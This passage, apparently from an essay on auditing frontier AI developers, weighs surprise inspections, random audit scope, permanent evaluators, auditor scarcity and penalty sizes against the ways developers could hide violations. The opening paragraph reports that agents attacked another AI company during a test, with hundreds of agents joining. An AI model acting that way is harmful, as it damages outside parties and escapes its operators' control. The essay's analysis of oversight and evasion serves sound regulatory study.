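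A lot of evidence can survive for weeks after an incident at an AI developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Weeks later, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had already acknowledged the incident by then, so the case is weaker evidence of what an auditor would find at a company that wanted to conceal one.

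The settings of a deployed system are much easier to change. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can alter a system's risks without changing the underlying model, for example by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or sending some users' requests to a different model. A developer that expected an audit on Monday could tighten a filter on Sunday and relax it on Friday. At AAL-2, auditors would compare the model they are testing with the one in use, which should expose a crude substitution but might miss a change made after they leave.

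Everyday security is similar. If engineers share passwords or copy model weights to poorly protected machines, a reminder from their manager may be enough to stop them for a week. An auditor who visits on a date the company knows in advance then sees it at its most careful.

Internal deployment, in which a company uses its own models before or without releasing them, falls between these cases. The company can withdraw an AI agent's permission to change its code just before an audit, but the agent's earlier changes remain in the code's history. An auditor therefore needs surprise if they see only a demonstration, but not if they get the complete history. The Illinois Act requires developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because the developers supply these summaries, sending them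 regularly does not make them reliable.

When auditors test a model's capabilities, unpredictable content matters more than an unpredictable date. A developer that knew the questions could train the model on them, even unintentionally. Brundage and his co-authors therefore want auditors to use private tests in environments that the developer cannot observe. Auditors could also plant distinctive data in the tests and later check whether a model had learned it. These measures make the content of a test unpredictable even if the developer has known the date for months.

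A surprise inspection can include notice, as long as the notice is shorter than the time needed to hide the violation. A developer might restore a filter in minutes, so an auditor would have to check it unannounced or monitor it automatically. But moving model weights to properly secured servers might take weeks, so an auditor could give three days' notice and still find them in the wrong place.

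### Few developers and scarce auditors

In the standard example, the inspector checks at random because checking every time is wasteful. This reason is weaker for audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. A developer covered by the Illinois Act has more than $500 million in revenue, so even $5 million a year would be less than 1% of its revenue.

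Suppose there are ten such developers and an audit costs $1 million. Auditing all of them every year costs $10 million, while auditing each with probability 0.25 costs $2.5 million on average. The Act's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a single incident that does more than $1 billion in property damage. If auditing at random instead raised the yearly probability of a $1 billion incident by more than 0.75 percentage points, the added expected damage would exceed the $7.5 million saved. Since an incident could do far more damage, auditing every developer every year looks like the better choice.

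Qualified people are harder to find than money. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. Many qualified people also own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and his colleagues worry that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Staff at the audited companies also have limited time. Gomez and colleagues warn that frequent audits take engineers away from safety work and can lead to "assurance fatigue".

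Auditors who have to visit every developer can still save effort by examining only part of what each one does. A large developer may run dozens of models, internal tools and customised versions, and no team can read all the logs. As in the example with two sites, a cautious auditor can have a strict reason to choose at random which parts to examine.

### When audits are too weak to deter

In the standard example, if a check finds a violation with probability $d$, the inspector must check at a rate above $0.2/d$ to deter violations. Nobody has measured $d$ for audits of AI developers, so the values in the table are illustrative.

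| Chance that an audit finds the violation | Yearly rate of audits needed to deter | Is one audit every year enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Above 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.15 | Above 1.33 | No |

If audits find 80% of violations, a regulator that audits every year is auditing about four times as often as it needs to. If they find 40%, it could still skip almost half the audits if it chose which ones to skip at random. If they find only 15%, even yearly audits aren't enough.

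Surprise could help here by raising the detection rate. Suppose auditors find poor security 40% of the time when they arrive without notice, but only 15% of the time when the company has had a month to tidy up. A yearly audit then deters the violation only if the company doesn't know the date. The auditor would be randomising to make each check more informative, whereas the inspector in the standard example does it to get by with fewer checks.

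However, the detection rate may be low for reasons unrelated to advance notice. According to Brundage and his co-authors, AAL-2 auditors cannot detect undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud. A surprise visit to headquarters will not reveal a training run in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Better tools for this problem include rewards for employees who report hidden projects and compute accounting, which compares a company's total computing power with its declared uses.

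The threshold of 0.2 also assumes a penalty four times as large as the gain. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists civil penalties under the Illinois Act of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A first penalty of $1 million is at least four times the gain only if the developer gained no more than $250,000 from the violation.

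A developer with revenue of $500 million takes in almost $10 million a week. If it could gain $10 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model a week earlier, an annual audit would have to find the violation more than 10 times out of 11 to deter it. This assumes that a developer that is caught loses the $10 million as well as paying the fine. If it kept the money, it would profit from the violation even when caught. A developer may also lose customers and staff because of a published audit report, which could deter it more than the fine, but those losses are hard to predict.

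Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, this is $600 million. If the Commission imposed the full amount, a chance of being caught of about 1.6% would be enough to deter a violation that brought the same gain of $10 million. Even if each audit found only 15% of violations, about one audit every nine years would provide that chance. For large developers, the size of the penalty can therefore matter more than the timing of the audit.

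An audit can also detect every departure from a standard and still leave the risk high if the standard is weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make advanced AI safe enough, and considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate. If he is right, a developer could pass every audit, announced or not, and still be dangerous.

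### Random dates, random scope and permanent presence

An auditor can keep the date of a visit secret, announce the date but keep the visit's scope secret, or stay at the company all year. To compare these options, suppose a developer has 40 systems. An auditor who visits once a year can examine eight of them, while permanent evaluators examine all 40 over the year. Anyone who examines a system while a violation is visible finds it with probability 0.8, and examining the system again does not raise that probability. The table shows the chance of finding each of three kinds of violation.

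| Violation | Random date, known scope | Known date, random scope | Permanent presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects every system all year, but the developer can correct it in a week | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Affects one system all year, and the developer can't correct it quickly | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Affects every system for one month and leaves no record | 0.07 | 0 | 0.80 |

A secret date works well against a lasting violation that the developer could otherwise fix before the visit, but it is almost useless against a lapse of one month, because a single visit in the year has only a 1 in 12 chance of falling in that month. To deter such lapses, the auditor would need to visit in more than a quarter of all months, or more than half if each visit found only 40% of violations.

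A secret scope works against a developer that hides a problem in a system it doesn't expect the auditor to examine. Brundage and his co-authors use the term "portfolio blindness" for the auditor's error of examining the best-known or best-behaved system and drawing conclusions about the whole company. If one of 40 systems is bad and the auditor examines eight at random, the chance of finding it is 0.16, which is still too low to deter. The auditor would need to examine at least 11 systems, or 21 if each examination found only 40% of violations. Violations that affect several systems are easier to find. If three of the 40 systems are bad, an auditor who examines eight at random finds at least one with probability 0.41, or 0.22 at the lower detection rate.

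Random scope is also the easiest of the three to introduce. The auditor already has a contract, a date and a room, and only has to withhold the list of systems until the visit begins. Drawing the list at random by a public method would let a regulator confirm afterwards that the auditor had not avoided awkward systems.

A known audit date causes another problem when the company changes quickly. Gomez and her co-authors cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would coincide with at most one release in three. A developer could schedule its riskiest release for the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and his co-authors propose additional reviews whenever a company starts a large training run, releases a model or has a serious incident. The developer knows when these reviews will happen, since its own decisions trigger them, but it can't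 avoid them by changing its schedule.

Permanent evaluators do best in every row of the table, and they don't need to arrive unannounced. At a detection rate of 0.4, they would have a 0.4 chance of finding each violation, which is still enough to deter. At 0.15, they would fail to deter violations too. Their advantage also depends on the developer not knowing where they will look next. If they checked the 40 systems in a fixed order, the developer could keep moving a violation to a system they weren't checking. The evaluators therefore need to vary their priorities and keep them private.

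Over several years, employees could learn the evaluators' habits. They would notice which message channels the evaluators read and which meetings they attend, and the evaluators might become reluctant to embarrass people they have lunch with every day. An employee's access may also be narrower than it sounds, because large companies restrict their most sensitive projects to a few people. Occasional visits from a second team, which has different members and chooses its own subjects, would help with these problems. Brundage and his co-authors include several independent teams at AAL-4.

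### Objections to surprise

A technical audit takes preparation because auditors need computing power, suitable software and help from the developer's engineers. An auditor who arrives unannounced may have to wait all day for someone who can open the logs. Gomez and colleagues add that short-notice reviews burden teams that may already be dealing with an incident.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Model weights are valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and an auditor who arrives unannounced and asks to see them is hard to tell from an intruder. Under the Illinois Act, a developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or removing material. Export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, and AAL-4 audits may require security clearances. These constraints limit the number of people who could carry out a surprise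 visit, so the developer will often know who might come.

But the developer can deal with these problems without knowing the day of the visit. It can vet the auditors, sign confidentiality agreements and set up a secure room at the start of the year. The auditor can then decide each month which logs to read and when to test the security of the offices. Internal auditors and embedded evaluators are especially well placed to make such checks because they already have passes and approved computers. Gomez and her co-authors see lower security risks with in-house auditors for the same reason, although outsiders may trust those auditors' conclusions less.

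Surprise could also damage cooperation. Auditors learn a lot from engineers who volunteer their worries, and Brundage and his co-authors expect companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes and to correct problems before the results appear. Staff who feel that the auditors are trying to catch them out may say as little as possible. But auditors can use surprise only for spot checks of filters, permissions and security. They can schedule well ahead the long conversations they need to understand how a company makes decisions or to examine a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and his co-authors recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion.

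An auditor may also be reluctant to surprise the client who pays for the audit. Under the Illinois Act, the fee can't depend on the findings, but a developer that disliked an auditor's methods could hire a different one the following year. Competing auditors might then promise plenty of notice and a narrow scope. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' freedom to choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying AI auditors. A regulator could, for example, assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, as in the experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat. But there are so few qualified auditors that the regulator might often have only two or three to choose from.
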